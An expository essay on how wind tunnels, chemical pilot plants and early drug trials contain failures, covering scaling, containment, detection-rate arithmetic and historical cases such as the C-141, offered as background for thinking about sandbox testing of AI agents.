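# Wind tunnels, pilot plants and phase one drug trials as places to fail safely, and their lessons for testing AI agents

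## What a test stage is for

A test stage is a trial of a new design under limits that make a failure less harmful than it would be in full use. Aircraft builders put models in wind tunnels, chemical firms run a small plant before they build a factory, and drug developers give a new compound to a few closely watched volunteers before they sell it to patients. In 1937 the American firm Massengill skipped this step and sold a liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, that nobody had tried on animals or people. The solvent was poisonous, and Junod, in *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*, puts the deaths at more than 100. In November 1961 engineers at Langley, a research centre of the US space agency NASA, put a model of the B-58, a bomber with a crew of three, in a wind tunnel to test it for flutter, a vibration that draws energy from the airstream and can break up an aircraft in flight. Rivera and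 Florance (2000), in *Contributions of Transonic Dynamics Tunnel Testing to Airplane Flutter Clearance*, record that the model did not survive the first runs with the wind on.

AI developers now face a version of the same problem. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using software tools with little supervision. A sandbox is a computing environment meant to stop a program under test from affecting anything outside it. How far a sandbox can do for an agent what a wind tunnel does for a wing depends on what makes any test stage work. Aeronautics, chemistry and medicine have the longest record on that question.

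### The four working parts

A working test stage combines similarity to full use, limited exposure, a barrier and a gate.

A test result holds for the full-scale case when the quantities that govern behaviour have the same values in both, a condition called similarity. For air flowing round a wing, one such quantity is the Reynolds number, which combines the air's speed, density and viscosity with the size of the wing. The match is rarely complete. Rivera and Florance point out that the Langley flutter models represented a theoretical aircraft, which could differ from the one the manufacturer built, and that tunnel tests alone did not clear any aircraft for flight. A test can also cover too little time to match the real case. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), the philosopher van de Poel notes that more than fifty years of running nuclear reactors is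 very little experience for judging a waste store that must stay safe for up to 10,000 years.

Limited exposure means putting little at risk by using a small object, few subjects, a low dose or a short run. Each of these limits can make the test less similar to real use, so the choice among them matters. Wind tunnel tests can use a scale model of the aircraft. Drug trials in people have no equivalent, so the first one limits the number of volunteers and the dose.

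When the chemist Leo Baekeland was asked to investigate a new electrolytic cell for making caustic soda and chlorine from salt, he built two full-size cells and ran them day and night for months under varying conditions. The builders of the Niagara Falls plant then started with only the smallest section that could operate. Kettering (1946), in *Leo Hendrik Baekeland*, repeats Baekeland's own estimate that this procedure cost $300,000 and prevented blunders that might have cost millions. Baekeland ran the tests himself, and nobody built a plant without this procedure for comparison. Still, because the cells were full size, their results didn't need to be scaled up, as results from most small trials do.

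A barrier stops a failure from reaching people or equipment outside the trial. In the Langley flutter tunnel, a screen upstream of the fan catches the pieces of a broken model. When a model begins to shake, the engineers can also open bypass valves that quickly reduce the speed and pressure of the air in the test section. This may save the model, and if the model still breaks, the pieces hit with less force. The valves help only if someone sees the trouble in time, so the control room is beside the test section, behind a large bank of windows.

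A gate is a point where someone must judge the evidence from one stage sufficient before the next stage begins. NASA calls its gates Key Decision Points. At each one, a designated authority decides whether a project is ready for its next phase, and may attach conditions that the project must meet by an agreed date. Gates differ in what happens when nobody decides. The US drug law of 1938 let a firm start selling a drug if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took no action, but the 1962 amendments required explicit approval.

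A trial can produce good evidence but have little effect if no decision depends on its result. The British naval surgeon James Lind gave six different treatments to twelve sailors with scurvy, two men to each. The pair who ate oranges and lemons did so well that one of them was soon nursing the others. Lind published the result in 1753, but according to Junod, the Navy did not supply citrus to its ships until 1795.

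### Keeping a loss small and keeping it inside

Containment is whatever keeps the harm of a failed test small and confined to the test. A trial can achieve one of these without the other.

An accident in another Langley tunnel, the 16-Foot Transonic Tunnel, shows that they do not always go together. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2002) describes how a full-scale model of an F-15 fighter's engine inlet broke away from its support at eight-tenths of the speed of sound. It flew downstream into the catch screen and the vanes that turn the air round the corner of the tunnel. Some debris went through the screen and damaged the fan blades. Before the test the engineers had analysed only the static loads on the model, and NASA suspected that dynamic loads had contributed. SpaceNews' *The first wind tunnel has gone back online and more are expected* put the damage at about $1 million. Langley had added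 the screen after a 1988 accident in the same tunnel, when a piece of metal broke off some machinery and destroyed fan blades.

A $1 million loss is small compared with losing a fighter in flight. The inlet had also had about 50 hours of testing and was near the end of its programme, so the engineers had already learned most of what they wanted from it. But the damage extended beyond the test, and the whole tunnel went out of service for repairs.

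A harmful dose in a first drug trial injures only the volunteers who took it, though their injuries may be serious. Treating few people limits the total harm, but only if the harm falls on people one at a time. Van de Poel distinguishes such individual risks, like those of nanoparticles in sunscreen, from collective ones, like a nuclear meltdown or an explosion at a chemical plant. Trying a sunscreen on twenty people instead of twenty thousand cuts the possible injuries a thousandfold. When one failure can reach everyone in the neighbourhood, or can spread, having few test subjects doesn't limit the harm in this way, and safety depends almost entirely on the barrier around the test.

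### What a test is worth

The detection rate of a test stage is the share of serious flaws that it reveals. An example with invented figures shows how much this rate matters. Suppose a design has a 20% chance of a flaw that would cost 100 in service. A test costs 2 to run, a flaw found in testing costs 1, and the test never rejects a sound design. Without the test, the expected loss is 20% of 100, or 20.

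| | No test | Test detects 80% of flaws | Test detects 10% of flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the test | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Flaws found in the test | 0 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Flaws met in service | 20.00 | 4.00 | 18.00 |
| Expected loss | 20.00 | 6.16 | 20.02 |
| Chance of a flaw after a pass | no pass to go by | about 5% | about 18% |

The better test removes more than two-thirds of the expected loss, while the weaker one costs slightly more than it saves. In general, a test is worth running when *p* × *d* × (*L* − *l*) is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance of a flaw, *d* the detection rate, *L* the cost of a flaw in service, *l* its cost in the test and *c* the price of the test. With these figures, *d* must exceed about 10.1%.

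The bottom row follows from counting outcomes for 100 such designs, 20 of which have the flaw. The better test catches 16 of them and passes 84 designs, 4 of which are flawed. The weaker test catches 2 and passes 98, of which 18 are flawed, so a pass lowers the chance of a flaw only from 20% to about 18%. A manager who sees only the word "pass" cannot tell these two cases apart. If the firm responds to a pass from the weaker test by putting twice as many units into service at once, and the cost of a missed flaw doubles as a result, the expected loss rises to about 38, which is worse than if the firm had run no test and stayed cautious.

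According to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, Massengill's control laboratory checked the company's elixir for appearance, taste and fragrance, and approved it. Those checks could not detect a poisonous solvent, so the approval was no evidence that the elixir was safe.

Containment limits the loss from a flaw found in the test, which the example sets at 1. If the barrier fails and the flaw does as much damage as it would have done in service, the expected loss is 22 even with 80% detection, compared with 20 without a test. At that detection rate, testing raises the expected loss if a flaw found in the test causes a loss of more than 87.5.

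A second test can be worth adding. After a pass at 80% detection, the chance of a flaw is about 5%, and another test with the same price and detection rate would cost 2 and save about 3.8. A third would save only about 0.8, less than it costs. These figures assume that each test has an independent chance of catching what the earlier ones missed. If two tests share a blind spot, the second adds little.

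Limiting exposure also lowers the chance of detecting harm. A side effect that occurs in one person in ten has about an 88% chance of appearing at least once among twenty volunteers. For a side effect that occurs in one in a thousand, the chance is 2%. A trial with twenty volunteers is therefore likely to reveal common harms but very unlikely to reveal rare ones, however carefully the doctors watch.

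The usual evidence for a test's detection rate is a comparison between its results and what later happened in service, because the results alone don't show what the test missed. Rivera and Florance describe both problems that wind tunnel tests caught and problems they missed. Tests on models of the C-5 transport revealed a possible flutter problem in the vertical tail, and the designers stiffened it. Models of the B-1 bomber spent about 18 weeks in the tunnel between 1972 and 1976 and showed no flutter problem, but the aircraft later developed wing oscillations of limited amplitude during high-altitude manoeuvres. Engineers reproduced the oscillations in tunnel tests between 1978 and 1983, at slightly different conditions. Such cases are hard to turn into a percentage because once designers correct a flaw on the model, nobody learns whether it would have appeared in flight or how bad it would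 have been.

The arithmetic also works only if someone can name the flaw and estimate the harm it would do. Van de Poel doubts that this is possible for technologies with little operating experience behind them. He starts from David Collingridge's dilemma. While a technology is young and easy to change, its social effects are uncertain, and by the time they are clear, the technology is often too entrenched to change. Van de Poel thinks better forecasting helps with the uncertainty but will not remove surprises. He proposes treating the introduction of a new technology as an experiment on society, run deliberately and in small steps, with monitoring and correction along the way. In the terms used here, such an experiment has nearly perfect similarity, since the test is real use, and its exposure can start low. But it has no barrier, and it often lacks the consent that a drug trial requires,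 because the people affected may be impossible to identify beforehand.

### How the three practices grew

Lind's trial came more than a century before the first wind tunnel. Francis Wenham designed that tunnel in 1871 for the Aeronautical Society of Great Britain, at a cost of about £25, according to Riddle in *150 years of wind tunnels*. Earlier investigators had measured air resistance on a whirling arm, a device from 1746. The Wright brothers tested more than 200 model wing shapes in a wooden box six feet long before their powered flight of December 1903. Governments then built many of the later tunnels. Langley opened its Variable Density Tunnel in 1923, a tunnel for full-scale aircraft in 1931 and a flutter tunnel in 1960.

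Chemical manufacturers developed the pilot plant, a small working version of a process used between the laboratory and the factory. Baekeland's work on the electrolytic cell led to the founding of the Hooker Electrochemical Company in 1903. Kettering traces a maxim that became widely quoted to that work. It advises people to "Commit your blunders on a small scale" and make their profits on a large one.

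Drug testing became compulsory later, after disasters. In response to the elixir deaths, Congress passed the 1938 law requiring firms to submit safety data before selling a drug. The 1962 amendments, passed after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects, also required firms to show that a drug works. Regulations issued in 1963 set out the phases of human testing more clearly.

Formal gates spread through engineering at about the same time. In *Perspective third-generation new product processes*, Cooper treats a NASA-based process of the 1960s as the first generation of the "stage-gate" systems that many firms later adopted for new products. He thinks these systems have generally helped, but complains that they take too long and create bureaucracy. To fix this, he proposes "fuzzy" gates, which can let a project through conditionally.

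## Wind tunnels and the problem of scale

A wind tunnel holds a model still and blows air past it. The forces on the model depend only on its motion relative to the air, so they are the same as if it flew through still air at that speed. A balance, a weighing device attached to the model's support, measures the lift that holds an aircraft up, the drag that slows it, and the pitching moment, a twisting force that raises or lowers the nose. Gauges connected to small holes in the model's surface show how the pressure varies along the wing.

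To carry a force from the model to the aircraft, engineers turn it into a coefficient. For lift this is

*C* = *F* / (½ρ*V*²*S*)

where *F* is the lift, ρ the density of the air, *V* its speed and *S* the area of the wing. The quantity ½ρ*V*² is the dynamic pressure. If a model wing has a lift coefficient of 0.5 at some angle to the wind, the designer multiplies 0.5 by the dynamic pressure and wing area of the real aircraft to find its lift. This works only if the coefficient is the same for both, and often it isn't.

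Wilbur and Orville Wright built their wind tunnel because they no longer trusted other people's aerodynamic coefficients. Their 1901 gliders lifted less than the tables of the German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal predicted. According to *Building a Research Establishment*, a documentary history from NASA, they first checked the tables by fixing a model wing and a comparison shape to opposite sides of a freely turning wheel on the front of a bicycle, then pedalling to make a wind. This test confirmed that the tables were faulty but was too crude to supply new ones. So they built a tunnel in their bicycle shop with a 27-mile-an-hour airflow and two balances, one for lift and one for drag. In about two weeks from late November 1901, they measured more than 150 wing shapes by this history's count, which is lower than Riddle's. The glider they designed from the results flew in 1902.

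The Wrights mostly used their tunnel to compare shapes, a fairly undemanding task because an error that affects every shape equally doesn't change their ranking. Laster, Stanewsky and colleagues (1998), in *Reynolds Number Scaling at Transonic Speeds*, report that engineers still have more confidence in tunnel comparisons between designs than in measurements of any one design's absolute performance. But a manufacturer that has promised a customer a certain range and payload needs to know the absolute performance.

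### Why equal Reynolds numbers make flows alike

By 1921 some critics held that wind tunnel results were worthless for design. The aerodynamicist Max Munk, writing for NASA's predecessor, the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, thought they were partly right. In *On a New Type of Wind Tunnel*, Munk (1921) warned that model tests would give "absolutely wrong" answers to some of the questions that mattered most to designers. Nobody could be quite sure beforehand which answers would apply to full-size aircraft. Munk had a reason to stress the faults of existing tunnels, because he was arguing for a new kind. But he also called tunnels the designer's chief source of information, and he could explain where the errors came from.

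The cause was viscosity, the internal friction of the air. Its importance in any flow depends on the Reynolds number:

*Re* = ρ*VL* / μ

Here ρ is the density of the fluid, *V* its speed, *L* a length such as the wingspan, and μ the viscosity. The units cancel, so the Reynolds number is dimensionless. It measures how strongly moving air tends to keep going, relative to the friction that slows it. The force needed to deflect a stream grows as ρ*V*²*L*². Friction grows as μ*VL*, the product of the viscosity, the rate at which speed changes across the flow (*V*/*L*), and the area (*L*²). The Reynolds number is the first quantity divided by the second.

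Munk's argument that equal values produce matching flows needs almost no mathematics. In it, two bodies of the same shape but different sizes sit in separate streams of fluid, with an observer beside each. The observers cannot pass a ruler, a clock or a weight to each other, so each has to measure in units of the body's length, the stream's speed, and the mass of a cube of fluid with sides as long as the body. In those units both observers record a length, speed and density of one. If the fluids had no viscosity, nothing would distinguish the two cases, and since equal causes have equal effects, the flows would have the same pattern.

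The observers must also measure viscosity, which in their own units is μ/(ρ*VL*), or one divided by the Reynolds number. If both get the same value, they still cannot tell their situations apart, so the flows must match. There is no reason to expect the same flow if the values differ, because the situations are then physically different.

Munk knew that tests at the same Reynolds number sometimes gave quite different results. He replied that the law guarantees the same possible flows in both cases, but there may be more than one. A slight change in the shape of the body, the smoothness of its surface or the turbulence of the air can decide which one occurs. Sometimes it even matters whether the wing was at a steeper or shallower angle a moment earlier. Two apparently identical aircraft might then behave differently too, so Munk thought the test had revealed something true about the design.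 This is a fair answer where the flow really is that sensitive, but an engineer needs repeated tests to tell such a case from an ordinary mistake. Munk also had evidence that the law usually works, because most results from two very different tunnels at Göttingen in Germany agreed well when he compared them at equal Reynolds numbers.

Munk's worked example shows how far an ordinary tunnel fell short of full-scale conditions. A model wing with a span of 3 feet sits in air moving at 60 miles an hour, or 88 feet a second. Munk took μ/ρ to be about 1/700 of a square foot per second, which gave the model a Reynolds number of 3 × 88 × 700, or about 185,000. The aircraft has ten times the span and flies one and a half times as fast, so its Reynolds number was 15 times as large, about 2,775,000. Munk's value for μ/ρ was ten times too high, since the value for air at the freezing point is about 1/7,000.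 Both Reynolds numbers should therefore be about ten times larger, but the aircraft's is still 15 times the model's.

With numbers this high, friction is too weak to matter over most of the flow in either case, but it is strong in a thin layer next to the wing, called the boundary layer. This is because the air touching the wing does not move relative to it, while air a very short distance away passes at nearly full speed. What happens in the boundary layer determines whether the air follows the wing's surface or breaks away from it, which engineers call separation. Separation can greatly change lift and drag.

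Most ways of making up the factor of 15 were impractical. Blowing the air 15 times as fast would mean 900 miles an hour, faster than sound. At the original speed, the model would need a span of 45 feet, making it 50 percent larger than the aircraft. Water would supply a factor of 13 because its viscosity is low for its density, but Munk calculated that driving it through a large tunnel would take too much power, and no model would withstand the force. Carbon dioxide offered too small a gain to justify sealing the tunnel.

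Munk proposed compressing the air, which raises its density but not its viscosity. At 15 atmospheres, the same model at the same speed has a Reynolds number 15 times as high. The forces on the model also rise fifteenfold, but at 60 miles an hour they are small at normal pressure.

### From compressed air to whole aircraft

Langley's Variable Density Tunnel of 1923 applied this idea. According to Embry-Riddle's *Wind Tunnel Testing*, a current university textbook, it ran at up to 20 atmospheres, and designers of the Douglas DC-3 airliner and the B-17 bomber used its measurements of wing sections. Matching the Reynolds number was not enough for the P-51 fighter, whose low-drag wing depended on a smooth boundary layer, so engineers relied on later Langley tunnels with less turbulent air.

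The Full-Scale Tunnel, which opened at Langley in 1931, tested complete aircraft instead of models, in a test section 30 feet high and 60 feet wide. Chambers (2014), a former head of the tunnel, writes in his history *Cave of the Winds* that early tests showed unexpectedly high drag from antennae, air intakes, rivet heads and the overlapping edges of metal panels. A small, smooth model lacks these details, and adjusting the air in the tunnel can't correct for the difference in shape. During the Second World War, engineers used the findings to reduce the drag of American military aircraft.

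The tunnel could reach only about 100 miles an hour. It stayed useful until 2009 because even supersonic aircraft have to take off and land, but it could not reproduce the effects of high speed. Munk had argued that designers could ignore the ratio of an aircraft's speed to the speed of sound, now known as the Mach number, as long as it was small. It was small in 1921, but by the 1940s fighters in a dive were getting close to Mach 1, and pilots were losing control of them.

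When an aircraft flies just below the speed of sound, the air speeding up over the top of its wings can become supersonic. This supersonic flow usually ends in a shock wave, where the pressure jumps over a very short distance. To reproduce the shock wave in a tunnel, engineers have to match the Mach number as well as the Reynolds number. In a tunnel at ordinary pressure they cannot set the two separately, because changing the speed changes both. A one-twentieth scale model at the correct Mach number, in the same air as the aircraft, has one-twentieth of the aircraft's Reynolds number.

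Compression works less well at high speeds because the forces on the model are already large at one atmosphere. In Munk's example, the dynamic pressure at 15 atmospheres would be about 7,000 pascals. At Mach 0.85 it is already about 51,000 pascals in air at one atmosphere, and it rises in proportion to the pressure. According to *Subsonic and Transonic Facilities*, a 1994 study by a US National Academies committee, models for low-speed tunnels could withstand at least 5 atmospheres, but the prospects were worse at higher speeds. A designer can thicken parts such as flaps to stop them bending or breaking, but then they are no longer true to scale. Laster and colleagues found that most tunnels used in aircraft development still fell short of flight Reynolds numbers by a factor of about ten or more.

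### Walls, supports and surfaces

Near the speed of sound, the walls of a wind tunnel make a large difference to the flow around a model. *Transonic Aerodynamics Wind Tunnel Testing Considerations*, a set of university lecture slides by Mason, describes two early problems: the flow choked in the space around the model, and shock waves bounced off the walls. Between 1946 and 1948, Langley engineers dealt with this by cutting slots in the walls so that air could pass through. The Arnold Engineering Development Center in Tennessee later used walls full of small holes. These holes produce tones, as blowing across a bottle does, and the noise can make the boundary layer on the model turn turbulent at a different place than it would in flight.

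Laster and colleagues describe an experiment that separated the effect of the tunnel from the effect of scale. An American and German team tested a one-tenth scale model of a modified Alpha Jet, a small military aircraft, in five tunnels, using the same support and the same people to assemble it each time. At equal Reynolds numbers and Mach 0.6, the drag coefficient was about 0.001 lower in one large tunnel than in another. The model filled 0.44% of the cross-section in the tunnel with the lower reading and 0.14% in the other, and the team attributed the difference mainly to the walls. When they corrected a similar set of readings for the pressure difference along the fuselage, the results from the two tunnels agreed much better.

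Other differences are harder to remove. The rod or strut that holds the model disturbs the air around it. Turbulence in the tunnel can change the boundary layer. When engineers put screens and a honeycomb into one Arnold tunnel, the pressure fluctuations fell to about a sixth of their previous level, and at subsonic speeds the flow over a test cone stayed smooth up to a Reynolds number about 20% higher. The roughness of the model also affects the flow, so the Alpha Jet model had a surface finish of 0.2 thousandths of a millimetre.

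Laster and colleagues call the results of such differences pseudo Reynolds number effects, because engineers can mistake them for effects of scale. Suppose a team doubles the pressure in a tunnel and sees the lift change. Doubling the pressure doubles the Reynolds number, but it also doubles the load on the wing, which then bends and twists more. Either could have changed the lift. If the team attributes the whole change to the Reynolds number and extends the trend to flight, the prediction will be wrong even though every measurement was correct.

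### What went wrong with the C-141

The Lockheed C-141 Starlifter was a military jet transport that entered service in 1964. During its early flight tests, pressures on the wing differed considerably from what engineers had predicted from tunnel tests. The first detailed account, Loving's *Wind-Tunnel–Flight Correlation of Shock-Induced Separated Flow*, refers only to a cargo transport. NASA's *Lockheed Martin C-141 Starlifter* identifies the aircraft and dates Loving's study to 1965.

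The engineers had known about the Reynolds number gap and tried to allow for it. On a large wing in flight, the boundary layer turns from smooth to turbulent near the front edge. On a small model it would stay smooth farther back, so tunnel engineers stick a strip of grit near the front of the model's wing to force the change early. The boundary layer is then turbulent over most of the wing, as it is in flight, but too thick for the wing's size. A turbulent layer's thickness relative to the wing falls with roughly the fifth root of the Reynolds number, so a tenfold shortfall makes the model's layer about 60% too thick.

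At Mach 0.75 this made little difference, and the pressures along the wing followed much the same curve in the tunnel and in flight. At Mach 0.85, slightly above the aircraft's cruising speed, a shock wave formed on top of the wing. It was farther back in flight than in the tunnel by about 20% of the chord, the distance from the wing's front edge to its rear edge. The C-141's wing had an average chord of about 20 feet, so the shock was about 4 feet behind the position predicted from the tunnel tests.

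When the shock moves back, the centre of lift moves back too, which pushes the nose down harder than the designers expected. The tail must then carry a different load to keep the aircraft level. Cahill and Connor (1979), in *Correlation of Data Related to Shock-Induced Trailing-Edge Separation and Extrapolation to Flight*, point out that such errors tend to be largest at high speed and high lift, the same conditions that determine how strong the wing has to be.

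Loving's team first considered whether the real wing had flexed more than the model. They tested wings with several amounts of twist and found that flexing explained little of the difference. They then turned to the boundary layer, the air near the surface that friction has slowed. This air has trouble flowing into the higher pressure behind a shock, and a thicker layer contains more of it. On the model, the layer separated from the surface sooner, and the separated air pushed the shock forward.

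To test this explanation, they moved the grit strip back from 7.5% of the chord to 50%, then removed it. Each change left a longer stretch of smooth flow and a thinner turbulent layer behind it, and the shock moved back. With no strip, the shock stood almost where it had in flight, and the team calculated that the layer at the rear edge of the wing had the same relative thickness as on the aircraft. The model had become less realistic at the front of the wing but more realistic at the back, where the separation occurred. In a test at a slightly steeper angle, removing the strip also raised the ratio of lift to drag by about 20%.

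Loving called the conclusion tentative. It rested on one wing, and the team knew from flight data where the shock should be, an advantage that the designers of a new aircraft don't have. He advised testing with the strip in several positions. If the shock hardly moves, designers can put more trust in the prediction, and if it moves a lot, they at least know that the prediction is weak. According to NASA's account, choosing the right position for the strip turned out to be "more an art than a science".

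In 1975 Lockheed tested half of a C-141 model, with one wing, in a new tunnel that covered the Reynolds numbers between earlier tunnel tests and flight. Cahill and Connor concluded that differences in Reynolds number explained the whole discrepancy, provided they compared each part of the wing at the same local angle to the air. But the tests showed that the effect of scale followed curves of very different shapes, so simple extrapolation from low Reynolds numbers would not have predicted the flight result.

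The Alpha Jet tests show the same problem in a simpler form. At Mach 0.6, with no grit on the model, drag barely changed until the Reynolds number reached 10 million, and then it began to fall. Extrapolating from only the results below 10 million would have missed the drop. Extrapolation is safe while the flow keeps the same character, but it fails when separation appears or disappears between test and flight conditions. Doctors who scale doses from animals to people face a similar problem.

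The tunnel's predictions were very accurate where the air stayed attached to the wing. In a study that began in 1970, Lockheed retested a C-141 model for NASA and corrected the results for the disturbance from the model's supports. The predicted minimum drag, excluding drag due to lift, was within 0.7% of the value measured in flight.

The C-141 also had a problem unrelated to the Reynolds number. Langley's flutter tests in 1962 had shown no flutter up to 120% of the design diving speed. But after the aircraft entered service, its horizontal tail oscillated during high-altitude flight tests when the elevator, the hinged rear part of the tail, was at an angle of about 8 degrees. Lockheed's analysis suggested adding balancing weight to the elevator. Langley engineers then reproduced the oscillation on a tunnel model and confirmed that this fix worked. The tunnel could reveal the flaw once someone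 set the elevator to the angle that caused it.

Wahls (2001), in *The National Transonic Facility*, lists other aircraft besides the C-141 whose flight results departed from predictions, including the F-111, the B-2 bomber and the space shuttle. Some of the surprises were pleasant, as with the C-5A transport, which cruised faster than predicted. Laster and colleagues say that nearly every new military aircraft had met significant surprises in flight. Airliners had fared better because each new one usually resembles earlier models, for which the manufacturer has both tunnel and flight results. These lists don't give a detection rate, since nobody compared the failures with all the predictions that came true.

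### Cooling the air

Because of cases like the C-141, governments on both sides of the Atlantic decided they needed tunnels with much higher Reynolds numbers. The US Air Force favoured a design that released air suddenly from a long pressurised tube, which would have given a few seconds of flow per run. It gave up the plan in 1974 as costs rose. NASA had meanwhile been working on a different method, making the air very cold.

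Kilgore (2008), in *Wind Tunnels*, traces the idea of cooling a tunnel's gas to a 1920 proposal by an engineer named Margoulis. Others revived it in 1945 but dropped it because they saw no practical way to cool a large tunnel. In 1971 Michael Goodyer, working at Langley, suggested it again for a small tunnel with magnetically suspended models. By January 1972 Kilgore and his colleagues had a tunnel with an 18 by 28 centimetre test section running cold. They sprayed liquid nitrogen straight into the stream, where it evaporated and cooled the gas.

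Cooling the gas in a wind tunnel raises the Reynolds number by making the gas denser and less viscous. At a fixed pressure, density is proportional to 1/*T*, where *T* is the absolute temperature, and viscosity is roughly proportional to *T*^0.9. The speed of sound is proportional to *T*^0.5, so colder gas moves more slowly at a given Mach number, which partly offsets the gain. Together, these effects make the Reynolds number roughly proportional to 1/*T*^1.4. Cooling the gas from 322 kelvin, the temperature of a hot day, to 116.5 kelvin multiplies the Reynolds number by about 4.15.

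Cooling the gas does not increase the force on the model, because dynamic pressure at a given Mach number depends on the pressure of the gas and not on its temperature. Engineers can therefore raise the Reynolds number without bending or breaking the model. The fan also needs less power because the gas moves more slowly. Engineers checked the principle by testing one wing section twice at Mach 0.85 and the same Reynolds number, first in warm gas at 4.91 atmospheres and then in cold gas at 1.19. The pressures along the wing section were identical. This agrees with Munk's argument, since density, viscosity and speed all differed between the tests and only the ratios were the same.

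Congress authorised the National Transonic Facility at Langley in 1976, and it became operational in December 1984. It uses cold nitrogen at pressures of up to about 8.5 atmospheres, and according to Kilgore it raised the available Reynolds number about tenfold. Because engineers can set pressure, temperature and fan speed independently, they can change the Reynolds number while holding the load on the wing constant, and so separate the effects of scale from those of the wing bending. European governments built a similar tunnel in Cologne.

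These tunnels are slow, however. The National Academies counted output in polars, runs of 25 measurements each, and put the Langley facility at 0.36 polars an hour and the European one at 1.5. The committee wanted a new American tunnel that could manage 8, at a much lower Reynolds number. Speed mattered because a new transport or fighter took 20,000 to 25,000 hours of tunnel testing. Laster and colleagues expected engineers to keep doing most testing in ordinary tunnels and to use the cold ones to check their methods for correcting the results.

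### Flight tests in small steps

Flight testing is the final check on both calculations and wind tunnel work, according to the National Academies' *U.S. Response to Changing Facility Requirements*. It puts a full-size aircraft, with its real structure, in real air. A failure can kill the crew, so test teams start with gentle conditions and gradually move to more demanding ones.

An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, heights and loads in which it may fly. On early flights the pilot stays well inside the predicted limits. To check for flutter, the team holds one speed, shakes the aircraft with a sharp movement of the controls or a vibrating device, and measures the damping, which is how quickly the shaking dies away. If the damping reaches zero, a vibration no longer dies out, and beyond that point it grows. Engineers on the ground compare the measurements, sent by radio, with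 the prediction before they allow the next speed.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the damping is 5% at 300 knots, 4% at 350 and 2.5% at 400. A straight line through the last two points gives 1% at 450 knots. But the fall is getting steeper, and if it steepens again by the same amount, the damping will be only 0.5%. A team that requires at least 2% would stop at 400 until someone had found the cause, or try a much smaller increase. Each step is an extrapolation, but a short one from measurements on the real aircraft.

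Teams raise the loads in the same way. Gauges on the wing measure the strain while the pilot flies tighter and tighter turns and pull-ups. The team may stop at around 80% of the design limit to compare the measured strains with the predicted ones before going further.

The C-141 figures show why the size of the steps matters. The tunnel and flight pressures agreed well at Mach 0.75 but disagreed badly at Mach 0.85. A team that went straight to Mach 0.85 because of the good agreement at the lower speed would have encountered the full error at once. If it had taken several steps in between and measured pressures at each, it would have had a chance to see the shock move away from its predicted position while the loads were still moderate.

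Small steps protect the crew only if there is some warning of trouble, and flutter can set in over a narrow range of speed. In July 1954 the tail of a British Victor bomber began to wobble during a fast, low test flight, then tore off, and the aircraft dived into the ground. Testing in small steps also misses problems in combinations of conditions that nobody flies. The C-141's tail was safe until a pilot used enough elevator at high altitude. Regulators require some tests outside the normal envelope for this reason. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, makes airliner manufacturers show satisfactory behaviour after a stall, the loss of lift that occurs when a wing meets the air at too steep an angle. The National Academies found that tunnel measurements at low Reynolds numbers were particularly unreliable for stalled aircraft.

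Tunnel engineers could also check their predictions against flight results. But Laster and colleagues note that the prototype often differs from the last design tested in the tunnel, and that tunnel staff rarely learn how well they did. Without that comparison, they have little basis for improving their methods.

### Tunnels and computer simulation

Computational fluid dynamics, or CFD, calculates airflow by dividing the space around an aircraft into many small cells and solving the equations of motion in them. The simulation has no tunnel walls or model supports unless the engineer adds them, and it can use the full-scale Reynolds number directly. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission once forecast that CFD would largely replace wind tunnels.

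As of 2026, simulation has not replaced wind tunnels. Embry-Riddle's textbook describes the two as complementary and says that tunnels remain indispensable for checking simulations of difficult flows. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology finished rebuilding its main tunnel in 2021, and NASA returned its 11-foot transonic tunnel in California to service in 2022 after extensive upgrades. Simulation has changed the role of tunnels by letting designers discard weak shapes early, so that fewer and better ones reach the tunnel, as Wahls reported as early as 2001. Designers then use the tunnel to take many measurements of the remaining shapes, including in conditions where the simulation may be unreliable.

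Speed was once a decisive advantage of wind tunnels over computer simulation. In 1998 a single result from the more complete kind of simulation took days or weeks, while a tunnel could produce about 100 measurements an hour. Computers are now far faster, but a simulation that misrepresents turbulence still gives wrong results. Most practical simulations use simplified models of turbulence instead of computing every small eddy, and engineers adjust those models to fit measurements.

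The textbook lists the flows that remain hard to predict: separation at high Reynolds numbers, the change from smooth to turbulent flow, and flows that vary rapidly with time. Separation and the change to turbulence also caused the C-141 error. If a simulation is adjusted to fit results from an ordinary tunnel, the two can therefore agree and both be wrong about the aircraft. To check such a flow independently, a designer needs measurements at or near the flight Reynolds number, either from one of the few cold tunnels or from the aircraft itself.

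## Pilot plants and the step from bench to factory

An aircraft manufacturer can build one full-size prototype, fly it and correct its faults before making hundreds of copies. A chemical firm usually builds only one plant of each design, so its prototype is also its finished product. Larcamp, an engineer at the American firm Union Carbide, drew this contrast in 1962 in *Design Data and the Role of the Pilot Plant*. A chemical firm therefore has to pay for the whole plant before anyone knows whether it works.

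A pilot plant lets the firm find some of the faults before it builds the factory. Engineers can leave out the steps they already know how to scale up. Larcamp advised making the pilot plant at least 50 to 100 times the size of the bench equipment. Even at that size it is expensive, because a crew usually has to run it day and night and the work takes a year or more.

In principle, a wind tunnel engineer can apply a scale model's results at full size by matching the Reynolds number. Chemical engineers can seldom scale up their results so directly, because heating, mixing and reaction speed change with size at different rates.

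### Why a safe flask can become an unsafe tank

Many reactions give off heat throughout the liquid, but in a simple vessel the heat can leave only through the walls. Suppose a chemist moves such a reaction from a 1-litre flask to an 8,000-litre tank of the same shape. The tank produces 8,000 times as much heat, but it is only 20 times as wide and tall, so its wall area is only 20², or 400, times as large. Each square centimetre of wall must therefore carry away 20 times as much heat.

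Heat flows through a wall at a rate proportional to the temperature difference across it. If the liquid in the flask stays 1 degree Celsius warmer than the cooling water, the liquid in the tank must be 20 degrees warmer to lose heat as fast as the reaction produces it. An engineer could keep the tank at the flask's temperature by supplying colder water, but problems arise when something disturbs the balance between heat produced and heat removed.

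As a rough rule, a reaction's speed doubles with every 10-degree rise in temperature, so one extra degree raises heat production by about 7%. In the flask, one extra degree also doubles the temperature difference between the liquid and its surroundings, from 1 to 2. This doubles the heat that escapes, so the liquid cools down again. In the tank, one extra degree raises the difference from 20 to 21, so the escaping heat rises by only 5%. Because heat production has risen by 7%, the liquid gets hotter still and the reaction speeds up again, which engineers call a runaway reaction.

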